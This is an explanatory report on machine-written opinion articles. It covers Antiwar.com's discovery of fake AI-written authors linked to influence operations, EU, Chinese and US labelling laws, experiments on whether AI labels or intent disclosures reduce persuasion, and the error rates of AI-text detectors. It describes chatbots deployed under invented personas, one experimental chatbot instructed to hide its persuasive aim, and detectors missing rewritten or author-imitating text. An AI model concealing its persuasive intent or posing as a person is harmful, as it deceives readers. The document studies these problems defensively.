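Editors usually have much less information than a provider, but they have the submissions. In spring 2026, Antiwar.com began receiving machine-written articles under deceptive identities. It published some before noticing the problem, and later took them down. *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site* describes how the site's small staff investigated.

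After an alert about two authors, the staff ran submissions through AI detectors. The detectors overestimated the use of AI, especially in articles that were grammatical, logical and well written, the qualities an editor looks for. The staff therefore contacted authors rather than rejecting whatever the software flagged, and some authors refused to speak on the phone.

In July, an article by one author arrived from another author's email address, and the staff began to suspect that one person or program was writing under several names. They had ChatGPT review every opinion article from the past year for signs of AI authorship and check the authors' identities. They also gave it the original Word files, including metadata such as each file's creation date.

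The staff identified two groups of suspicious authors. The first was the two authors from the original alert. The second had at least three members and possibly a fourth, and the files from three of them had strikingly similar metadata. The staff found nothing to connect the two groups. Authors from both groups had also appeared in about half a dozen other outlets, some of them since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those early bylines could belong to older invented personas or to real writers who later began using AI.

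The site says OpenAI emailed it in November about the Iranian operation, a month after publishing *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The first group's two authors were among those OpenAI had identified. The site replied with its findings on the second group, which OpenAI had not previously identified. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo thought this group looked like a different operation with a similar approach.

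The evidence is much better for the first group because OpenAI had also found the same two authors through their accounts. For the second group, the most useful evidence is the metadata and the email sent from the wrong address. Even these can have innocent explanations, such as a shared template or a colleague who submits articles for several people. A refusal to talk on the phone proves little, since a writer may be shy, busy or afraid.

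ChatGPT's opinion on who wrote an article is weak evidence. Like a detector's score, it is a guess from the text, and Antiwar.com had already seen such guesses badly misjudge clean prose. A chatbot asked to look for suspicious authors in a year of articles will probably name some even if there are none. The first group was not a real test, because the staff already suspected both of its members. ChatGPT was more useful for comparing the files, because a person could then open them and check.

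Antiwar.com now runs every submission through ChatGPT. If an article is flagged, the site either rejects it or asks the author for a phone or video call, partly to confirm that the author wrote it. Rejection isn't automatic because ChatGPT's answers regularly include the caveat that they are only an assessment. The calls are the best part of this procedure because, although an operator could hire someone to take them, inventing seven writers would require seven convincing people. But the calls take time that a site funded by small donations can hardly spare, and authors who use a pen name for their safety may not want an editor to upload their files to an AI company.

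### Proving that someone exists

Agencies and forums get too many contributions for staff to phone every contributor, but they can email the address on each comment and count the comment only after someone clicks a confirmation link. This would expose a forged comment if the form gave the victim's real address, but not if the forger supplied an address they controlled. It would also lose some genuine comments, because people ignore emails. When the Southern California air agency wrote to 172 people after the fact, only five replied, though more would probably respond to a message that arrived within seconds of their comment.

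Forums have a harder task because many are meant for people who post anonymously. Daily Kos prohibits "Pretending to be someone you're not", but "Hoskins" got in anyway. Stricter checks could do serious harm. ChangeMyView, for example, could have exposed the Zurich team's invented rape victim only by making real victims prove what had happened to them.

Personhood credentials, a proposed compromise, would prove to a website that a user is a person without revealing which person. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would first check that the applicant is real and has no credential already. The applicant's phone would then store a digitally signed credential. When the person joined a forum, the phone would send a cryptographic proof that it held a valid credential, along with a code that stayed the same on that forum but differed on every other site. The forum could use the code to limit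 each person to one account without learning their name, and two forums could not compare codes to find members they shared.

Such a limit would have stopped the student who filed 7.7 million net neutrality comments. It would also have seriously hindered the French agency's network, which had more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. It might do little against the Chinese operation, which had thousands of accounts across scores of platforms. For example, if 5,000 accounts were spread evenly over 50 platforms, each platform would have 100, and several hundred staff could cover those with their own credentials. Campaigns could also pay other people to lend their credentials. A credential also doesn't show whether its holder wrote a text or believes it.

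Requiring credentials would most hurt people who have trouble proving who they are or good reason not to try. Homeless people and undocumented immigrants may lack the papers an issuer requires, and refugees may not trust a government to issue a credential. Losing a credential, or having a forum ban it, could shut a person out completely. If the issuer kept its records poorly or the cryptography failed, anonymous critics might be identified.

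The targets of these operations face that danger. One group that Anthropic investigated had compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. The Chinese operatives filed abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts. If a platform demanded proof of identity from every account that attracted enough reports, such operatives could choose who had to provide it.

Identity checks therefore make most sense where the number of people matters, and institutions can use them without restricting who may speak. A newspaper can verify a contributor privately and still print a pen name. An agency could read every comment but include only verified ones when counting how many people support or oppose a rule. A worker afraid of an employer could still send in evidence without being verified, and the student's 7.7 million comments would count as at most one person.

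## Who must disclose AI authorship, and do labels change readers' responses?

A newspaper that checks a contributor's identity knows who sent a column, but its readers see only the text and the byline. Some governments now require an AI label, a notice that an AI system wrote or helped write a text. The European Union's requirement, Article 50 of its AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026.

### What Europe requires

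The European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has a separate rule for published text.

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50 in July that extend the chatbot rule to bots on social networks. A notice in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the rule, and neither does calling the bot an "assistant". AI agents, which independently carry out tasks such as sending emails, must also disclose whom they are acting for. In an influence operation, that would be far more revealing than the fact that a machine wrote the message. But the chatbot rule applies only when the system communicates with people directly, so it would not cover an operator who reads a generated reply, approves it and posts it.

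The rule for published text applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI in their work. They must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, which include politics, health, the environment and consumer safety. Opinion columns can count as informing the public, because the guidelines define informing as communicating "knowledge, opinions or facts". The duty also applies to deployers who use open-weight models.

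| Opinion text | Does Article 50 require a notice? |
|---|---|
| A campaign group's AI-written article about a tax, checked only for spelling | Yes |
| An AI-written newspaper column whose substance an editor has checked | No, if the newspaper takes responsibility for it |
| A bot that argues with people on a social network | Yes |
| A post that a private person generates in their spare time | No |
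| An email to a regulator that a model drafts and a person sends | Probably not, because private correspondence is not publication |
| A product review | Probably not, unless it deals with something like health or safety |

The exemption for private people ends when they regularly earn money from the activity, so it would not cover paid commenters. Social media companies that only carry other people's posts are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels, but Article 50 does not require them to.

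Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output, the only Article 50 duty that lawmakers delayed. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted that day that the grace period had ended.

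Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but SpaceXSI and Moonshot AI are not on the Commission's list. Those that signed the section on labelling published material include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and a few news sites, such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania. Newspapers have less reason to sign because they can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Meta signed but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people" (PPC Land).

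### If an editor has checked the text

The exception for reviewed text is wide. Nobody has to label an AI-written column if a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it.

Article 50 does not define human review, but the European Commission's guidelines interpret the term strictly. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the text's substance, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither is having a second AI system review the first one's article. If an editor approves a column and a model then substantially rewrites it, the exception no longer applies.

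The exception makes sense because readers can hold a newspaper responsible for a false claim whether a reporter or a model wrote it. If newspapers had to label every article that a model had helped with, readers would soon see the label so often that they would ignore it. But the exception also lets a careful newspaper publish a column written entirely by a model without telling its readers.

Article 50's exemption for text under editorial review would probably also have covered a column by one of the seven Iranian freelancers if a European weekly had run it after a proper review. An editor can check every fact in a column without discovering that its author doesn't exist. Article 50 deals with whether AI wrote the text and doesn't address false bylines.

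For operations that run their own websites, the condition about responsibility may matter more than the one about review. Under the guidelines, publishers should make the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find. If the French advertising agency behind about 70 imitation local newsrooms did the same thing today, it would break the law unless it either labeled its articles as AI-generated or had people check them and identified who was responsible for publishing them. Either step would make the sites less convincing as local newsrooms.

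### China and the United States

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. Services that generate text must add a visible label, for example at the beginning or end, and put hidden information about the text's origin in the file. People who post generated material must declare it, including private users, whom Article 50 exempts. Platforms must check for the hidden information and other traces of AI, then tell readers that the material is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated.

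Unlike Europe's rules, the Chinese rules make no exception for text that an editor has reviewed. A user can ask a service for unlabelled text, but the service must explain that the user then has a duty to label it, and must keep a record for at least six months. These rules close several of the gaps in Article 50. The records could also help a government identify anonymous critics, which is a serious danger in a country that punishes dissent.

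American state laws are much narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an account whose activity is almost entirely automated, so it doesn't apply to a person who generates a column and submits it by hand. California's later AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. In Utah, businesses must tell consumers who clearly ask that they are dealing with AI.

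A broad American labelling law would probably face a free-speech challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature and treated an author's decision to leave out their name as part of free speech. An AI label reveals less than a name does, but it still forces writers to add a statement they would rather leave out and that may make readers trust them less.

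The size of a required label can be a free-speech problem. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-generated election material, in a case about a parody video of Kamala Harris. The label the law required would have filled the whole screen.

American courts have been more willing to accept rules requiring disclosure of who paid for political advertising. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court removed limits on corporate political spending but upheld a requirement that election advertisements identify their sponsors. A law requiring campaigns to identify themselves might therefore survive a court challenge more easily than one requiring them to disclose their use of AI.

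### What newspapers disclose

American newspapers rarely disclosed using AI before Europe's rules took effect. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined about 186,000 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, the detector that the Technology Policy Institute later used on FCC comments, flagged 9.1 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated.

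The team also found that Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of opinion pieces from the same summer in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7 percent of the papers' news articles. The gap was largest at the *Washington Post* (5.5 versus 0.55 percent) and smallest at the *New York Times* (2.9 versus 1.8 percent). Across the three papers, the share of opinion pieces flagged rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in the first nine months of 2025.

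Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI writing is common and that Pangram can detect it. But when they tested it on articles published before ChatGPT, it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces. Errors at that rate would account for only three or four of the roughly 156 opinion pieces that Pangram flagged in the summer of 2025.

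A flagged column may be only partly AI-written. Pangram classified 86.5 percent of the flagged opinion pieces as a mixture of human and AI writing, and about 0.6 percent of all opinion pieces as fully AI-generated. Its classifications cannot show whether a person wrote a mixed piece and had a model polish some paragraphs, or edited a model's draft.

Guest writers, who include senators, chief executives and Nobel prize winners, seem to account for most of the difference between opinion and news in how often Pangram flagged articles. It flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of pieces by the papers' veteran columnists. In many cases a model may have replaced the assistant who used to write for a politician or executive, but readers may still reasonably want to know if a senator's argument came from a chatbot.

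Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to find out how often newspapers told their readers about AI use. Only seven articles disclosed it, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI use. These articles came from the wider set of newspapers and were not specifically opinion pieces, so they don't show how often columns in the three national papers disclose AI use. The team does, however, describe AI use there as almost completely undisclosed too.

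Some of the undisclosed uses were more serious than polishing. Pangram flagged answers in *Dear Annie*, a widely published advice column, as AI-generated, though readers presumably expect the columnist to write them. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters.

The team also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human-written. It found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. Differences in topic may explain some of the gap. But a fact-check should have caught many of these errors, which suggests that many of the AI-generated articles would not have qualified for Europe's exception.

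A newspaper may not know that text it prints was written with AI. The *Calexico Chronicle*, in California, ran an article that Pangram classified as human-written apart from a quotation about planting trees at schools. The person quoted had probably used AI to write the statement and sent it to the reporter. Russell and colleagues suggest that when outside contributors submit a piece, editors ask them to state how they used AI. This would help honest contributors follow a newspaper's rules, but an operator who has invented an author can also lie about using AI.

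### Do readers change their minds less?

Russell and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 76 percent of Americans said it was important to know when they are reading AI-generated text, and 56 percent said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. People's predictions of their own reactions are weak evidence of how a label would affect them, so researchers have tested the effect directly.

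In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o arguing for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They randomly assigned readers to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author. The message on each policy was the same in all three groups.

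The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Readers who saw the AI label shifted 0.11 points further than those who saw no label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them.

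Disbelief does not explain this result, because 94.6 percent of the people who saw the AI label accepted it. But some readers suspected AI anyway. Without a label, 31 percent thought a machine had written the message, 39 percent thought a person had and the rest were unsure. The label therefore changed the beliefs of about 64 readers in every 100. If the true average effect were at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, and these readers accounted for all of it, the label would have reduced their shift by

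$$\frac{1.73}{0.946 - 0.31} \approx 2.7 \text{ points.}$$

They would still have moved by about 7 points. The experiment cannot rule out that labels slightly reduce persuasion, but a label that leaves about 70 percent of the effect would be a weak defence.

The AI label may have made the text less persuasive than the human label did. Readers who saw the AI label shifted their views 1.04 points less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers excluded participants who disbelieved their labels, the gap was 1.82 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

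Among older readers, the gap between the AI and human labels was 3.13 points and statistically significant, though age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested. Most labelling laws put a notice on AI-generated text and leave human-written text unmarked, so comparing AI-labelled messages with unlabelled ones is the better guide to a law's effect.

The study's design may have understated how much an AI label would weaken a message in practice. The label described the author as an "expert" model, which is more flattering than a plain "AI-generated". The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so suspicious readers would have found fewer mistakes to confirm their suspicion.

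### Why some studies find a penalty

Other researchers have found that labels make readers think less of a text. Russell and colleagues cite studies in which disclosing machine authorship made news seem less credible. Gallegos and colleagues mention similar results for public health messages, donation appeals and social media posts. They also cite a study by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had done all the work.

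The results differ partly because these studies mostly measured what people thought of a text and its source, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. Someone can think poorly of a writer and still accept the argument. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the AI label in the Gallegos experiment did not lower accuracy ratings either.

The effect of a label probably also depends on the kind of text. A headline makes a claim without giving reasons, so readers have little to judge it by except the source. The messages by GPT-4o set out evidence and expert opinion, which readers could assess. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal and human. That would make sense for the Zurich team's invented trauma counsellor, whose account would lose most of its force if readers knew the counsellor did not exist.

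The choice of policies may also have affected the result. The researchers chose the four policies partly because few people had firm views on them. On a subject such as abortion or immigration, readers who dislike the argument might use the label as a reason to dismiss it, while those who already agree might ignore the label. The average effect could still be small.

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

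An AI label identifies what produced a text, but readers may care more about who is trying to persuade them and how. An intent disclosure tells readers what a message or chatbot is meant to persuade them of, and how. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared AI labels with intent disclosures in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect.

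They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They took the chatbot's instructions from the *Levers* experiments and chose issues from those experiments on which persuasion had worked relatively well. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and the order to hide its persuasive aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

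| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The AI label had almost no effect. The estimated difference between the AI label and no notice was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about −2 to 2. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none, so they could rule out a meaningful effect. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a significant difference, which could happen because too few people took part.

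In this case the label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98 percent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30 percent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. The result therefore doesn't show how a label would affect someone who mistakes a social media bot for a person. The results for the GPT-4o messages are better evidence on that point, because most readers did not know in advance that AI had written them.

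The intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw it came up with more objections during the chat, found the chatbot more manipulative and felt less warmly towards it, although they were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. They did not leave the chat sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group.

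Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice as a whole, so it isn't clear which part of the disclosure made the difference. All participants had already read that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing that somebody wanted to persuade them was not enough by itself. The order to hide the aim is an obvious candidate, since few people like to learn that someone is deceiving them. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so its notice might have a smaller effect.

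Even with the full disclosure, people's views shifted by 6.3 points. Participants in the election experiments also changed their views despite knowing the AI's aim. People seem able to give an argument less weight because of its source without dismissing it, which is reasonable if it contains facts that are new to them. The effect of the disclosure might also fade as people get used to such notices.

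Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see the EU's rules on political advertising as a possible model for intent disclosures. Those rules require advertisements to identify their sponsors and, when a campaign uses personal data to target people, to explain how it selected them. The rules do not cover chatbots. In its guidelines, the Commission already expects AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so an intent disclosure would add the agent's goal and instructions.

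### Is less persuasion the aim?

The label in the experiment with written messages informed readers very well. It raised the share who believed AI had written the message from 31 to 94.6 percent. Readers then mostly decided that AI authorship was no reason to reject the argument, which they were entitled to do. The two experiments therefore seem discouraging for AI labels only if labels are meant to make text less persuasive.

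The Commission justifies Article 50 as a way to help people make informed decisions and to reduce deception and "manipulation at scale". The experiments support the first reason much better than the second. Gallegos and colleagues similarly conclude that reducing persuasion should not be the main argument for disclosing who or what wrote a text.

Less persuasion is not always an improvement. A health department might use a chatbot to answer questions about vaccines, with accurate information and its own name on the screen. If disclosing the intent to persuade halved the chatbot's effect, some people might go unvaccinated. The case for disclosure would then have to be that people have a right to know when a government is trying to change their minds, even for their own good. That principle seems sound, but following it could mean fewer vaccinations.

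A right to know also leaves open which facts people most need to know. If the columns by "Ervin B. Hoskins" had been labeled "AI-generated", the label would have been true and might have led an editor to ask questions, but readers would still have taken the writer for an American who used a chatbot. A notice naming the Iranian operation behind the columns would have been much more informative, even if a person had written every word.

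### When deceivers leave out the label

These notices all depend on someone being willing to provide them. Article 50 formally applies to operators outside the EU who intend people there to read what they publish, but an authority would first have to identify them, and it could hardly collect a fine from a contractor in Iran or Russia. People who run influence operations already lie about their names and nationality, so they are unlikely to be honest about which software they use.

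If honest writers use labels and deceivers don't, the labels can make the deceivers look more trustworthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models wrote 300 of 1,000 columns, and that 10 of those 300 came from influence operations. Without labels, a given column has a 30 percent chance of being machine-written. If honest users of AI label 200 of the columns, 100 of the remaining 800 are machine-written, or 12.5 percent. Those 100 include all 10 deceptive columns, which made up 1 percent of all columns but make up 1.25 percent of the unlabelled ones. A reader who treats a missing label as a sign of honesty would therefore trust unlabelled columns more, even though they are slightly more likely to be deceptive.

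If labels lower a writer's credibility, as some of the studies suggest, they put writers who disclose AI use at a disadvantage and give others a reason to stay silent. This is especially unfair to someone who has a model correct the English in their own argument, because readers may assume, as they did with headlines, that AI wrote all of it. Labels that distinguish "generated" from "modified" text should help, though many readers may notice only "AI".

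A labelling duty still has some value against deception, because some influence work comes from advertising agencies and consultants inside the EU, and established companies have reputations and assets to lose. An authority that finds an unlabelled, unreviewed article on an agency's website could fine the agency without proving that the article is false or that anyone believed it. But it would have to prove that AI wrote the article, which is difficult from the text alone.

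A disclosure of intent is harder to enforce because it can be false as well as missing. A campaign could say that its chatbot provides neutral information while instructing it to argue for one side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The provider of a hosted model may have the instructions and could compare them with the disclosure, but if the model was downloaded, an auditor would have to get the instructions from whoever runs it.

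## Can machine-written opinion text be recognised from the text itself?

An authority that wants to fine someone for leaving out an AI label has to prove that a machine wrote the text, and often the text is its only evidence. An editor who suspects that a column is machine-written faces much the same problem. Both can use their own judgement or a detector such as Pangram. They can also check for a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, but this works only if whoever ran the model added one.

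### Human readers

Ordinary readers rarely notice machine-written argument. In the 2022 experiment on an assault weapons ban, almost everyone took the generated messages for human writing.

People who read a lot of one kind of text do better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, gave five admissions officers at an American public policy programme 100 application essays, half of them AI-written according to the commercial detector GPTZero. In a pair with one essay from each half, the officers' ratings would identify the AI-written one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

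The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected AI had written. This held even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing and for whether AI had actually written it. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's can therefore get a lower mark even if no one runs a detector.

People can become very good at recognising machine-written text with enough practice. eSchool News (2025) describes a comparison of five detectors with five people, such as teachers and editors, who knew AI writing well and were used to analysing language. Only one detector, Pangram, outperformed all five people, with a success rate of 99.3 percent. But an agency that receives 20,000 emails can't have experts check every one.

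### Measuring predictability

One family of detectors uses the same calculation that produces machine-written text, the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ of each word given the words before it. Models mostly write with high-probability words, so a detector can run a model over a finished text and average the results:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $n$ is the number of words. A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about −0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about −4.6. The more predictable the text, the closer $s$ is to zero, and the detector flags text that scores above a chosen threshold. Binoculars, a more elaborate detector of this kind, compares how predictable a text is to two different models.

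Clear human prose is predictable too, so detectors can mistake it for machine-written text. Antiwar.com's staff found that detectors flagged their best-written submissions. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some detectors failed on every human-written text, though the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised these texts as human (The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*).

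Short texts cause a different problem. An average over ten words swings much more than an average over 200, so more human-written texts will land above the threshold by luck. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how much more. If human writing is equally predictable on average at every length, the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, is

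$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $n_0$ is the length for which someone set the threshold and $n$ is the length of the text. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z$ is the threshold's distance above the human average, in standard deviations at length $n_0$. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, $z$ is 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root is one half, the distance shrinks to 1.16 standard deviations, and the detector wrongly flags about 12 percent of human-written texts.

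Binoculars behaved much as the formula predicts. Janga and Zhan set its threshold to flag 5 percent of human passages 200 tokens (words or word fragments) long. At ten tokens, the same threshold flagged 29 percent. The simple average of log probabilities flagged only 1 percent of ten-token human passages, because short human passages scored as less predictable than long ones. Its threshold was therefore too strict at that length to catch much machine-written text.

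Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the false positive rate at 5 percent, but short machine-written passages were still harder to detect because they contain less evidence. Binoculars detected 59 percent of machine-written passages at 200 tokens and 10.5 percent at ten. The false positive rate also depended on the kind of text. At 50 tokens, the simple detector, using the same threshold for both, wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8 percent of news passages.

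Janga and Zhan tested only two small open-weight models, so their detection rates may not apply to text from current chatbots. Their main recommendation, that a detector should be able to report that there is not enough text to judge, doesn't depend on those rates.

### Trained classifiers

Developers can train a classifier on large numbers of human-written and machine-written texts until it can separate them. Pangram is one such classifier. According to Epoch AI, a research group, its makers repeatedly train it on difficult human-written examples to reduce false positives.

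A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2. At fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale, it labelled between 90 and 98 percent of human passages as AI. Even with the best threshold for each type of text, it wrongly flagged 31 to 78 percent of human passages.

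The commercial products did far better. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial interest in any of them, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The false positive rates for two of the detectors were:

| Human-written text | Average length in words | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.45% |
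| News articles | 460 | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Restaurant reviews under 50 words | | 2.5% | 3.3% |

These figures make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and type of text using the same passages they then tested. The 0.08 percent for news is also less precise than it looks. One wrong flag among the 300 human-written news articles would be 0.33 percent, so the lower figure makes sense only as an average over the comparisons with the four models. One wrong flag in 1,200 would give that figure.

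Small tests can't establish very low error rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, and neither labelled any of them as machine-written. But a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written texts would still have a 13 percent chance of making no errors on 200 of them.

Larger tests support a false-positive rate far below 1 percent for Pangram on longer texts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a period before AI text was common. The closest figure for opinion pieces comes from the newspaper audit, where Pangram wrongly flagged five of 5,029 texts, or about 0.1 percent. The company's own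 estimate in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* is lower, at roughly one in 10,000 (0.01 percent) overall.

Even a false-flag rate of 0.1 percent adds up for people who write often. If errors were independent, a columnist who published 50 pieces a year would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag that year. The errors probably aren't independent, because a writer whose style gets one piece wrongly flagged is more likely to be flagged again. False flags would therefore fall repeatedly on a smaller number of people.

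Earlier research found that several detectors were more likely to flag people writing in a second language. Recent evidence is more reassuring, at least for the best detectors. Isley and colleagues checked essays from people who applied to a competitive master's programme in English before ChatGPT was available. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8 percent of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3 percent. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But the result may not extend from these applicants to someone with basic English who writes to a planning office.

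The choice of detector still matters a great deal. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 study of 13 detectors whose false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written. Originality.ai, which had done well in the Authors Guild's test, flagged 19, including 10 percent of the fiction passages.

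Epoch AI also tested the detectors on text by three leading models of the time. Each detector missed at most two of 297 passages when the models answered a plain request, but 10 to 18 percent when the models imitated a particular author. Detection is also weaker in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram caught about 71 percent of machine-written text in those languages, and an open-source detector caught 36 percent. A flag from most detectors is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result, especially outside English.

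### How much a flag proves

A low false positive rate doesn't mean that most flags are right. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector catches 90 of those. The other 9,900 people wrote their own. If the false positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}900f}$$

| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
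|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 2.5% | 248 | 27% |

The first rate is Pangram's for news articles, and the last is its rate for very short restaurant reviews. The same product could therefore be fairly reliable for long letters to an agency but wrong about most of the short comments it flags. At a rate of 1 percent, an agency that discarded every flagged submission would lose the submissions of 99 people to remove 90 generated texts.

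The reliability of a flag also depends on how common machine-written text is. If 5,000 of the 10,000 submissions were machine-written, a detector with the same 90 percent catch rate and a 1 percent false positive rate would be correct in about 99 percent of its flags. Admissions is closer to this case, since 56 percent of applicants in the latest cycle had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written. An agency usually doesn't know the share in advance, so it can't tell how reliable a flag is from the detector's advertised accuracy.

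Detectors are better at estimating how much of a collection is machine-written than at judging one text. In the example with a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector flags 189 of the 10,000 submissions, or 1.89 percent. Someone who knows both error rates can correct for them:

$$\frac{0.0189 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 0.01$$

The correction recovers the true share of 1 percent, even though more than half the flags were wrong. This is one reason to take surveys such as the newspaper audit more seriously than an accusation against a single columnist. But the correction works only if the error rates are accurate for that kind of text, and those rates can change whenever a new model comes out.

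### When people and models write together

In the examples so far, each text was assumed to come from either a person or a machine. But many people write a draft and have a model correct it, or correct a draft written by a model. Both processes could produce nearly identical columns, and a detector can analyse only the final wording.

Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such texts, but it is less reliable than the "AI" label. GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included.

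Even a correct flag can be hard to interpret. A detector may flag an abstract that a researcher wrote and a model then lightly edited. That edit would break the rules of a journal that bans all use of AI, but a journal that allows help with grammar would be accusing an honest author if it treated the flag as evidence of misconduct.

Detectors often miss text that a model has rewritten. In *Large Language Model Turnover*, the detector Pangram labelled from 26.5 percent of rewritten abstracts in the social sciences to 45.2 percent in the health sciences as fully human. The share varied strongly with the version of the model that rewrote them. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen submissions to its position paper track, where researchers argue for a view. An author's chance of being flagged could depend on which chatbot they used as well as how much they used it.

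Detectors also disagree most about such texts. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles that Pangram had already classified. The two detectors agreed on 98.4 percent of the articles Pangram had classified as human-written but only 78.4 percent of those it had classified as AI-generated, probably because they treat mixed text differently. A newspaper or agency would first have to decide what AI help it allows. Even then, it would have to ask the writer how the text was produced, because whether a sentence is acceptable may depend on how it was written.

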